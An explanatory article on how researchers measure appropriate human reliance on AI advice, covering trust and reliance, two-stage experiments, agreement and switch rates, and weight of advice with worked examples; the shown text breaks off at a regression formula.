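# Measuring Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice

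## Trust, reliance and the basic experiment

Appropriate reliance on AI advice roughly means following an AI system's recommendations when they are good and rejecting them when they are bad. The question comes up wherever a system recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor reads a breast scan alongside a program's assessment or a loan officer sees a program's recommendation on an applicant. Both the program and the person make mistakes, so the quality of the final decisions depends heavily on which answer the person chooses when the two disagree. Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology study this mostly through experiments in which they know the correct answer to each case, called the ground truth, and can score the person's own answer, the advice and the final decision against it.

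Research on advice long focused mainly on how to make people accept more of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this aim fits AI badly. It makes much more sense for a bank whose adviser earns a bonus on the products a client buys than for a hospital, which wants correct diagnoses. A doctor who would have found a cancer alone does worse if she accepts a wrong recommendation and misses it. Accepting all advice also makes decisions only as accurate as the program and wastes whatever the person could have added.

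### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on automated machinery such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Under this definition, trust does not apply when a person can check every output or has nothing to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior, such as taking the advice or leaving the autopilot on, and an observer can record it directly.

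Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to become vulnerable to somebody, or as the state of vulnerability that results from acting. Lee and See separated these using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A nurse may believe that a dosing program has made few mistakes, feel confident in it, plan to use it, and then enter the dose it recommends. Factors such as workload, doubts about one's own skill, and the effort of switching the system on also influence this sequence. A researcher who defined trust as the behaviour would count all of those influences as trust.

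Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues describe a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but follows the advice after concluding that this is still the best decision available. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but do not have enough time to engage it. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust by counting accepted recommendations, or reliance by giving people a questionnaire about trust.

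### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the main ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use a machine that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result, and noted that it can cause both misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of having them.

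Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs in 1 hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the fault-free hours. Over 1,000 hours, the operators hear one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who ignores the alarm is usually right to do so, but will also miss the fault. Whether this counts as disuse depends on how much harm a missed fault does, which suggests that "too little reliance" is harder to define than it sounds.

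Lee and See linked both failures to trust, the attitude behind them. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. They also described trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its condition at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run.

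These additions matter because a person can have perfectly calibrated trust in the overall system and still choose badly. A user who correctly expects a system to be right 80% of the time may not know which 20% of its recommendations are wrong.

### Judging reliance case by case

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice in each case, together with acting on that distinction. A person can therefore trust an adviser in general and still be right to reject a particular recommendation. The definition includes acting on the distinction because a person may notice that the advice is wrong but not dare to contradict a system that seems to have more authority. An experiment that records only answers cannot separate that person from one who noticed nothing, since both give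 the wrong answer.

Over-reliance is following advice that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that the person should have followed. Schemmer and colleagues define both terms more narrowly. In their definitions, over-reliance is giving up a correct initial answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong initial answer despite correct advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that about ten used an older approach, which compares only the final answer with the advice. If a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the person would have been wrong without the advice, and they see an ethical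 difference between errors caused by the AI and errors people make on their own. Their narrower count seems better for measuring how advice affects decisions, while the older one is better for measuring how often wrong answers get past the human check.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance by how the case turned out or by whether following the advice was the better choice given what was known beforehand.

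### Random and systematic errors

How well a person can choose when to follow an AI's advice depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues adopt the distinction between random and systematic errors from Talone's *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (2019). Random errors follow no identifiable pattern, so nobody can pick them out, whereas systematic errors follow a pattern that a person may learn to spot. For example, a program that labels every very short hotel review as fake makes systematic errors, and a user who has noticed the pattern can discount its verdicts on short reviews.

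Schemmer and colleagues say that if all errors are random, the person should always follow the AI when it is more accurate on average and never follow it when it is less accurate. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *q*, and the person follows the AI in a blindly chosen share *f* of cases, the expected accuracy is *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*. This lies between *p* and *q*, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the better of the two. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, blindly following the AI in half the cases gives an expected accuracy of 75%.

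The rule also needs an unstated assumption, that the person cannot tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI's errors are random and it is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The person is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the cases and 50% on the hard half, which is 70% overall, and can tell easy from hard. If they keep their own answers on the easy half and take the AI's on the hard half, they are right 85% of the time, compared with 80% if they always follow the AI. So even when random errors make the AI's mistakes impossible to spot, a person can still judge well when to ask for help.

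A person can learn more from an AI's errors when they are systematic. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes what the person learns as a mental model of the system, a rule that says for each input whether to trust the AI. A perfect rule would allow the best performance the pair can reach, but real users build an imperfect one over many interactions. Older automation research gives some support to the idea that people can learn such rules. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and that people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

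People may not learn a pattern even when they can. In the experiment behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated the AI relative to themselves. They also expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at another, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They were left with an incomplete picture of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

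Which of the two kinds an error belongs to probably also depends on the observer. A mistake that a radiologist recognises at once may look like pure chance to somebody without medical training. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, largely lay people and workers hired online. Some of what those studies score as poor discrimination may reflect errors that the participants could not have detected.

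### The two-stage design

The standard experiment comes from psychological research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" gives the advice. The judge answers a case alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers repeat this over many cases and compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the ground truth.

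In a 2023 experiment of this kind, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people, recruited online, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The correct answers were known because the reviews came from an existing collection in which paid workers had written the fakes. Participants first read an introduction to the task and the AI, which did not state the AI's accuracy, and practised on two reviews with feedback. They then judged 16 reviews without feedback. For each one, they chose "genuine" or "fake" and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before seeing the AI's verdict. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. All participants could then change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. At the end, they answered a short questionnaire on trust. They earned 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

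The program was 86% accurate in general, so 16 ordinary reviews would have contained only about two wrong verdicts, too few to learn much about how each participant handled bad advice. The researchers therefore picked eight reviews on which the program was right and eight on which it was wrong. On these reviews the program was no more accurate than a coin toss, and participants had no way of knowing this in advance. The results can show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they would go wrong with the same program in ordinary use.

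Experiments need to record a person's first answer because the final answers alone can mislead. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues imagine a case in which the AI gives correct advice ten times and incorrect advice ten times, and the person is initially right in ten of the twenty cases. If the AI is also right in eight of those ten, a person who ignores the advice completely will still finish with eight correct answers out of ten on the cases with correct advice. A researcher who saw only the final answers might conclude that this person is good at accepting correct advice, even though the advice changed nothing.

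The alternative is a concurrent design, in which the advice appears with the task and there is no first answer to record. Raees and Papangelis found 20 studies with a sequential procedure and 4 with a concurrent one, with some studies using both. Results from the sequential procedure may not carry over to settings outside the laboratory, where people often see the recommendation with the problem. Somebody who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from somebody who has not started thinking.

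Even when a person has recorded a first answer, some cases reveal little about reliance. If the AI agrees with that answer and the person keeps it, it is unclear whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, so Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases from their measure of reliance. They also exclude cases in which the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, since the new answer matches neither the person's first answer nor the AI's advice and so hardly shows reliance on either.

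### An example with 100 cases

In an invented example, a person and an AI system work through 100 yes/no cases in a two-stage experiment. Both are right in 60 cases, only the person is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in 6 of the 10 cases where only the person was right. The person changes no other answers.

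| Who is right at first | Cases | Person switches to the AI's answer | Final answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 21 | 79 |

Before the advice, the person is right in 60 + 10 = 70 cases. The AI is right in 60 + 20 = 80. The final answers are correct in 60 + 4 + 15 + 0 = 79 cases, so the final accuracy is 79%, compared with 70% for the person alone and 80% for the AI alone. After the advice, 15 of the person's answers changed from wrong to right and 6 changed from right to wrong, which gives the same total of 70 + 15 − 6 = 79.

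The advice clearly helped, although the person would have done one point better by accepting all of it. Different responses to the advice can also produce the same 79%. A second person with the same first answers would finish at 70 + 9 = 79% if they switched in only 9 of the 20 cases where the AI alone was right and kept their answer in all 10 cases where they alone were right.

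## Agreement rate and switch rate

The two people in the 100-case example both finish with 79% of their answers correct, but one switches to the AI's answer 21 times and the other only 9 times. Call them Ruth and Tom. The simplest way to describe how differently they treat the advice is to count how often each ends up with the AI's answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define two such counts, which they call the agreement fraction and the switch fraction:

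- agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers
- switch rate = cases where the person switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice

Ruth's final answer matches the AI's in the 60 cases where her first answer and the AI's were both right, the 10 where both were wrong, and the 21 where she switched. Her agreement rate is therefore 91%. Her first answer differed from the advice in 30 cases and she switched in 21 of them, so her switch rate is 70%. Tom's agreement rate is 79% and his switch rate is 30%.

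Switch fractions are comparable across papers only if they use the same denominator. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction in their text as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice, which would be 21% for Ruth. But the formula in their appendix has the same denominator as the formula above and gives 70%.

### Overlap between person and AI

Ruth's agreement rate of 91% overstates how much she follows the AI. She and the AI gave the same answer in 70 of the 100 cases before she saw any advice, so her agreement rate would have been 70% even if she had never looked at it. The advice accounts for only 21 of the 91 points.

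If people always keep a first answer that matches the advice, the agreement rate is *o* + (1 − *o*) × *s*, where *o* is the share of cases where the first answer matches the advice and *s* is the switch rate. For Ruth this is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91.

The overlap *o* depends heavily on how accurate the person and the AI are. On yes/no questions, if the person is right with probability *q*, the AI is right with probability *p*, and their errors are unrelated, they match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A person who is right 90% of the time matches an 80% accurate program in 74% of cases and a 90% accurate program in 82%. If a hospital with doctors this accurate replaced the first program with the second, agreement would rise by eight percentage points even if no doctor read the program's output.

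*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting re-arrest. On average, the person's own judgement matched the AI's in about 67% of cases, ranging from about 51% on the fake hotel reviews to 78% on judging whether book reviews were positive. Somebody who ignored the AI completely would have these same agreement rates, so someone comparing only these rates would wrongly conclude that people rely on AI much more when judging the book reviews.

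The switch rate in the same data works out to roughly 29%, and the agreement rate to roughly 76%. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, which happened in about 21% of all cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, which happened in about 13% of cases, they gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. People mostly kept their own answers, and their agreement rate was high mainly because the AI so often gave the answer they already had.

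### Good and bad judgement can produce the same rates

The switch rate excludes cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, but neither measure depends on which answers are correct. The table shows people who respond differently to the advice in the 100-case example. They all give the same first answers, 70 of which are correct.

| Person | Switches where only the AI was right (of 20) | Switches where only the person was right (of 10) | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Final accuracy |
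|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Tom | 9 | 0 | 79% | 30% | 79% |
| Ruth | 15 | 6 | 91% | 70% | 79% |
| Worst possible with 21 switches | 11 | 10 | 91% | 70% | 71% |
| Best possible with 21 switches | 20 | 1 | 91% | 70% | 89% |
| Perfect judge of the advice | 20 | 0 | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| Accepts all advice | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Ruth's agreement and switch rates are almost identical to those of a perfect judge, who would get 11 more cases right. Someone with exactly Ruth's rates could have a final accuracy anywhere from 71% to 89%.

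There is also no single switch rate that is best for everyone. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreement cases, so someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by switching in all 30, while someone who can always tell switches only in the 20 where the AI is right. A training programme that lowered the switch rate from 100% to 67% might have taught people to recognise bad advice, or it might have taught them to reject advice at random, which would make them less accurate than before.

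Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on advice. Judging whether that reliance was appropriate also requires the ground truth. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) use it to split the disagreement cases by whether the person or the AI was right. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found agreement fraction in 8 studies and switch fraction in 8, but they excluded any study that measured reliance only through agreement, switching or accuracy.

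The agreement rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, which is sometimes an advantage. For example, an employer may never learn whether rejected candidates would have done better than those hired, but can still count how often managers pick the program's candidate. The agreement rate also doesn't require the answer a person gave before seeing the advice, which workplace records usually don't include.

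The agreement rate works best for comparing randomly assigned groups that see the same cases and the same advice. The overlap should be about the same in every group, so differences in agreement reflect how people treated the advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) used it this way in *Does More Advice Help?*. They asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw another worker's verdict. The second opinion lowered agreement with the AI, especially when the other worker opposed the AI more often. When the researchers compared participants' decisions with the correct answers, they found that those who saw the second opinion followed less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and that their accuracy did not change significantly.

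The switch rate is better for studying who gives way to advice and when. He and colleagues gave 249 people difficult logic questions and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. Researchers can also analyze switching case by case, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does with 206 disagreement cases from 27 people. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (1 would mean no association). This held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right, but the sample is small and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results.

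### Where the switch rate misleads

A person who changes an answer after seeing advice might have changed it anyway. This is hard to detect on a yes/no question, because a person who first disagreed with the AI can only switch to the AI's answer.

People's judgements can be quite unstable. In an experiment in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), participants predicted three times whether each of 20 defendants would reoffend. Their predictions for the same defendant agreed 75% of the time on average. Some of the inconsistency may be a response to how the profiles presented the defendant's race, which differed each time. The repeats were also mixed in with other defendants, and I expect people would be more consistent than this if they saw the same question again a few seconds later.

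If people would change a share *b* of these first answers without advice, and still change them when they see it, then the advice changed at most (*s* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) of the rest. With *b* at 10%, Ruth would have made 3 of her 21 switches anyway, and the advice changed her answer in at most 18 of the other 27 cases, or 67%. With *b* at 40%, the figure falls to 50%. People probably change their answers without advice most often when they were unsure to begin with, so some of the link between low confidence and switching may have nothing to do with the AI.

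Measuring *b* requires showing people the question twice without advice in between. Researchers could withhold the advice on some randomly chosen cases and still let participants revise their first answers. The share of answers changed on those cases would estimate *b* imperfectly, since people may read something into the missing advice.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with the help of an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on some randomly chosen decisions. This raised acceptance of the remaining advice among people who considered themselves financially expert and tended to lower it among people who didn't, although the quality of the advice was the same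 throughout. A difference in switch rates between two systems can therefore come from how often they give advice and to whom.

The switch rate also leaves out every case where the advice confirms the first answer, which for Ruth is 70 cases out of 100. We can learn little about reliance from these cases, but confirmation can still affect what people do. Suppose a doctor leans towards "no tumour" but plans to order another scan to be safe. If the program also reports no tumour, she may cancel the scan. If she does and both are wrong, the advice has done harm, but the switch rate excludes the case because the advice matched her first answer. Ruth and the AI are both wrong in 10 cases.

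One partial fix is to record confidence before and after the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does on a seven-point scale. A rise in confidence after the AI confirms a person's answer is a sign of influence that a switch rate would miss. People may also abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Lu and colleagues argue that this may imply a very high level of distrust, which is one reason they don't restrict their measures to cases of disagreement.

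Tasks with more than two options raise different problems. At least ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such tasks. In a study by He and colleagues with four options per question, a person could start with A, see the AI recommend B, and finish with C. The formula counts this as a disagreement without a switch, as if the person had ignored the advice, even though the advice may have prompted them to drop A. The person and the AI can also disagree when both are wrong, and a switch from one wrong answer to the other still counts as a full switch.

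Second thoughts are easier to see when questions have more than two options. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on 40 four-option questions, then switches to the AI's answer on 20, keeps the first answer on 12, and moves to another option on 8. The switch rate is 50%, but the person changed 70% of the answers. If the 8 moves to other options were second thoughts, split evenly between the two remaining options, 4 to each, then perhaps 4 of the 20 switches to the AI's answer were second thoughts too. This is a rough guess, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting and the advice itself may have prompted the rethinking.

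### Does asking for a first answer change behaviour?

Researchers can observe switching only if they ask for a first answer, but answering first may change what people do next. Anchoring is the tendency of a final estimate to stay close to a starting number. People could anchor on the advice in a concurrent design and on their own first answer in a two-stage design. Both effects would make reliance look lower in two-stage experiments than in concurrent ones.

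Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this on predictions of re-arrest. They recruited 531 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each participant profiles of 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each profile, participants estimated the probability of re-arrest within three years and separately predicted whether the person would be re-arrested (yes or no). They judged the first 14 profiles alone and learned the true outcome after each one. For the next 25, they received no feedback but were shown the probability estimated by a statistical tool with an accuracy of about 66%. About half of the participants saw the tool's estimate together with the profile. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

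The researchers found no evidence that people who saw the tool's number straight away anchored on it. Participants who made their own prediction first ended up significantly closer to the tool's number, and the two groups predicted almost equally well. Perhaps seeing the gap between their own number and the tool's prompted people to correct themselves, but the researchers can't confirm this from the experiment. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each profile, and people who think that briefly may not become very attached to a first answer.

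Participants in the experiment moved their probabilities substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed a yes/no prediction to match it, so a switch rate based on the yes/no predictions would make the tool's influence look small. Deriving the yes/no answers from the probabilities doesn't work either, because participants often predicted re-arrest when they had put its probability well below 50%. Fogliato and colleagues think participants likely switched so rarely because the tool displayed only a probability, since participants in an earlier study who saw a yes/no verdict changed their answers to match it more readily.

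Other comparisons had different results. Fogliato and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants who recorded an answer before seeing the advice made better predictions. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), as described by He and colleagues, tested three ways to reduce over-reliance by making people think before accepting advice: having them answer first, adding a delay, and giving advice only on request. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the AI's output did. If that result holds generally, two-stage experiments understate how often people would accept wrong advice shown from the start.

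*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared giving people with relevant training AI help from the start with giving it afterwards as a quality check, as they marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. For counts of arousals, the later help did much better. The study's measure of improvement against an AI baseline was about four times as high on average, and systematic under-counting fell by about 24 percentage points. Timing alone made no significant difference when the researchers scored individual arousals. Many participants preferred help from the start, which they found faster and more reassuring. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the later check made people rely on the AI less or just more selectively.

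I think asking for a first answer sometimes changes behaviour, in a direction that depends on the task. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a concurrent design, since people whose job is to check an AI's labels usually see the label upfront.

Researchers can estimate switching in a concurrent design by adding a control group that answers the same cases without advice. The rate at which the control group matches the AI gives the overlap *o*. If *A* is the agreement rate of the group with advice, the average switch rate is (*A* − *o*) ÷ (1 − *o*). With Ruth's numbers this is (0.91 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30, which recovers the 70%. The method assumes that the two groups are alike and that advice never drives people away from an answer they would have shared with the AI. It also can't identify which people switched or on which cases. But because participants answer each case only once, changes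 of mind unrelated to the advice don't inflate the estimate.

Most of the evidence still comes from two-stage experiments. They made up 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, but this share probably overstates how common the design is in the wider field. The review included only studies with an explicit measure of appropriate reliance, and researchers cannot compute RAIR or RSR without a participant's first answer. The samples were fairly large, averaging about 309 people, but nearly all consisted of lay people, and about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

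Seven of the studies used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. This lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, but it can distort both measures if they place the errors at random. With Ruth's 70% accuracy and the AI's 80%, random errors would give an overlap of 62%, compared with 70% in the example, where the two tend to fail on the same cases. Real systems seem to be closer to the example. In the data of Berger and colleagues, when the AI was wrong and one unaided person was right, a second unaided person was right only 47% of the time, so the AI's mistakes were mostly on cases that people also found hard. If a simulated AI sometimes fails on easy cases, participants can catch those errors much more easily.

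## Weight of advice for numerical estimates

A switch rate suits a choice between fixed options, but a lot of advice comes as a number, such as a price, a dose or a probability, and people often move only part of the way towards it. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants shifted their probabilities a good deal while rarely changing their yes/no predictions. The weight of advice records this partial movement as a fraction of the initial gap:

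- weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI system estimates 160, and the person settles on 130. The person moved 30 of the 60 sweets between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Someone who stays at 100 has a weight of 0, and someone who copies the AI has a weight of 1. The final estimate is therefore a weighted average of the first two, here 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130. The formula needs the person's first estimate, so researchers use it in two-stage experiments.

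### Underweighting of human advice

The measure comes from experiments in which one person advised another. Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Yaniv were among its early users. The simple standard for comparison in these experiments was for the judge to move halfway from their own estimate to the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and moving halfway gives the judge the best result on average.

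Most people give advice less weight than their own estimate, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range for the average weight on advice, while Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put it at 0.30 to 0.35. Averages pooled over many experiments are closer to 0.4. The finding was already standard when Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the field in *Advice taking and decision-making*.

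Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argued that people give advice too little weight because they know why they hold their own opinion but not why the adviser holds a different one. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give the opinions of others about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate, the best estimate is the plain average of all the opinions, including one's own, so two advisers should get a total weight of 2/3, four should get 4/5 and eight should get 8/9.

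Access to one's own reasons can't be the whole explanation. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2018), who secretly swapped participants' first estimates with the advice. Participants then favoured the number they believed was their own, even though any reasons they had supported the other one. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) found that people averaged when combining two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, despite identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgements. In the study's tests, neither access to reasons nor inflated beliefs about oneself adequately explained this overweighting of one's own estimate.

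### Advice labelled as coming from an algorithm

A low weight on a program's advice could therefore mean that people distrust programs, or only that they discount advice from any source. Logg and colleagues tested these explanations by giving people the same number under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some participants read that the figure was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

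Participants gave the number a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The researchers found the same pattern in other tasks:

| Task in Logg and colleagues | Participants | Weight, "people" label | Weight, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting song chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
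| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a man's weight, "another participant" against "an algorithm" | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Participants in Logg and colleagues' romantic attraction experiment gave human advice a weight 0.11 lower than algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues also described the experiment to 119 researchers in the field, who predicted on average that people would give human advice a weight 0.14 higher.

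The comparison between labels is sound, but it doesn't show that anybody relied too much or too little. Participants may reasonably have guessed that an algorithm drew on more data than "another participant" did. Logg and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment with 671 people, who learned that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. The weights were 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. Against one randomly chosen peer the best weight is 0.5, and against the average of 314 peers it is 314/315, or practically 1. So participants gave the algorithm more weight and still fell much further short of what it deserved. (The paper's discussion also prints the figures 0.26 and 0.66 as if they were weights. They match the shortfalls, 0.50 − 0.24 and 1.00 − 0.34, and a reader who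 took 0.66 for the weight on the algorithm would think people came close to using it well.)

Logg and colleagues asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants to guess the man's weight and to forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave advice less weight than the online participants did, and they gave it little weight under either label. Online participants who received "algorithmic" advice made more accurate forecasts than professionals who received it, though three forecasts are too few to judge anybody's accuracy well. For one forecast, the advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, but such sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline, so people who ignored the advice probably did better on that question.

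When people choose between sources outright, there may be no shift in their estimates to measure. In another of the experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before making one of their own. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that preferring one source did not predict whether or how people used its advice.

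### Small gaps and clipping

The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined and researchers have to drop the case. Dropping it loses the same information as leaving confirmations out of the switch rate. Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence in those estimates, even when they didn't change them.

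If the gap between the first estimate and the advice is small but not zero, the weight can become extreme. Suppose a person first estimates 158, receives the advice 160, and then settles on 150. The weight is (150 − 158) ÷ (160 − 158) = −4. If the same person has a weight of 0.3 on nine other questions, the ten-question average is −0.13, as if they usually moved away from the advice.

Researchers commonly clip weights of advice, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Logg and colleagues did so, noting that most weights fall between 0 and 1 anyway. Clipping limits the extreme values, but it also hides some real behaviour. Someone who distrusts a program so much that they lower their estimate from 100 to 90 after it recommends 160 gets a 0, the same as someone who never looked at the recommendation.

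Clipping negative weights to 0 can also make people who ignore advice seem to use it. Suppose the advice is always 20 above someone's first estimate. They ignore it, but when asked again they change their estimate by 6, upwards half of the time and downwards the other half. Their weights are 0.3 and −0.3, which average 0. After clipping, the weights are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. Much of an average weight of 0.2 might therefore come from changes that have nothing to do with the advice, which can also inflate a switch rate. This matters less when a study compares two groups who answer the same questions, as in the label experiments, since the inflation should be about equal in both groups.

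When the advice is a probability, its weight also depends on the scale. Suppose a person starts at 50%, receives advice of 99%, and ends at 90%. In percentage points, they moved 40 out of 49, a weight of 0.82. In log odds, the weight is 0.48, because 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and 90% means odds of only 9 to 1. Either scale is defensible, so a study that uses probabilities should name its scale.

### Ignoring, copying and compromising

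An average weight of 0.5 can come from people who move halfway to the advice every time, or from people who ignore it in half of the cases and copy it in the other half. Soll and Larrick (2009) distinguished these strategies as averaging and choosing. In their four experiments, people chose either their own estimate or the advice outright in close to half of the cases and averaged the two in only about a fifth.

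Two people can both have an average weight of advice of 0.5 and still differ in accuracy. Suppose a person's errors and an adviser's errors are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of an error) of 20 units. If the person always averages the two estimates, the standard deviation falls to about 14. Picking one of the two by coin toss leaves it at 20, so the person gains nothing from the advice.

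Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model the decision in two steps. A person first declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises, each with some probability. If they compromise, the model draws the weight from a distribution between 0 and 1. The average weight is then the probability of adopting plus the probability of compromising times the average compromise weight. Someone who declines in 40% of cases, adopts in 10% and compromises in 50% at an average of 0.5 has an average weight of 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.35. Someone who declines in 65% of cases and adopts in 35% has the same average weight.

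*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied such a model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the pattern varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. This makes it risky to compare average weights across experiments without also looking at their distributions.

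### Estimating the weight by regression

Dividing separately on each question causes the trouble with small gaps, and a regression avoids it. Rebholz (2023) writes the final estimate as

- final estimate = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × initial estimate + error

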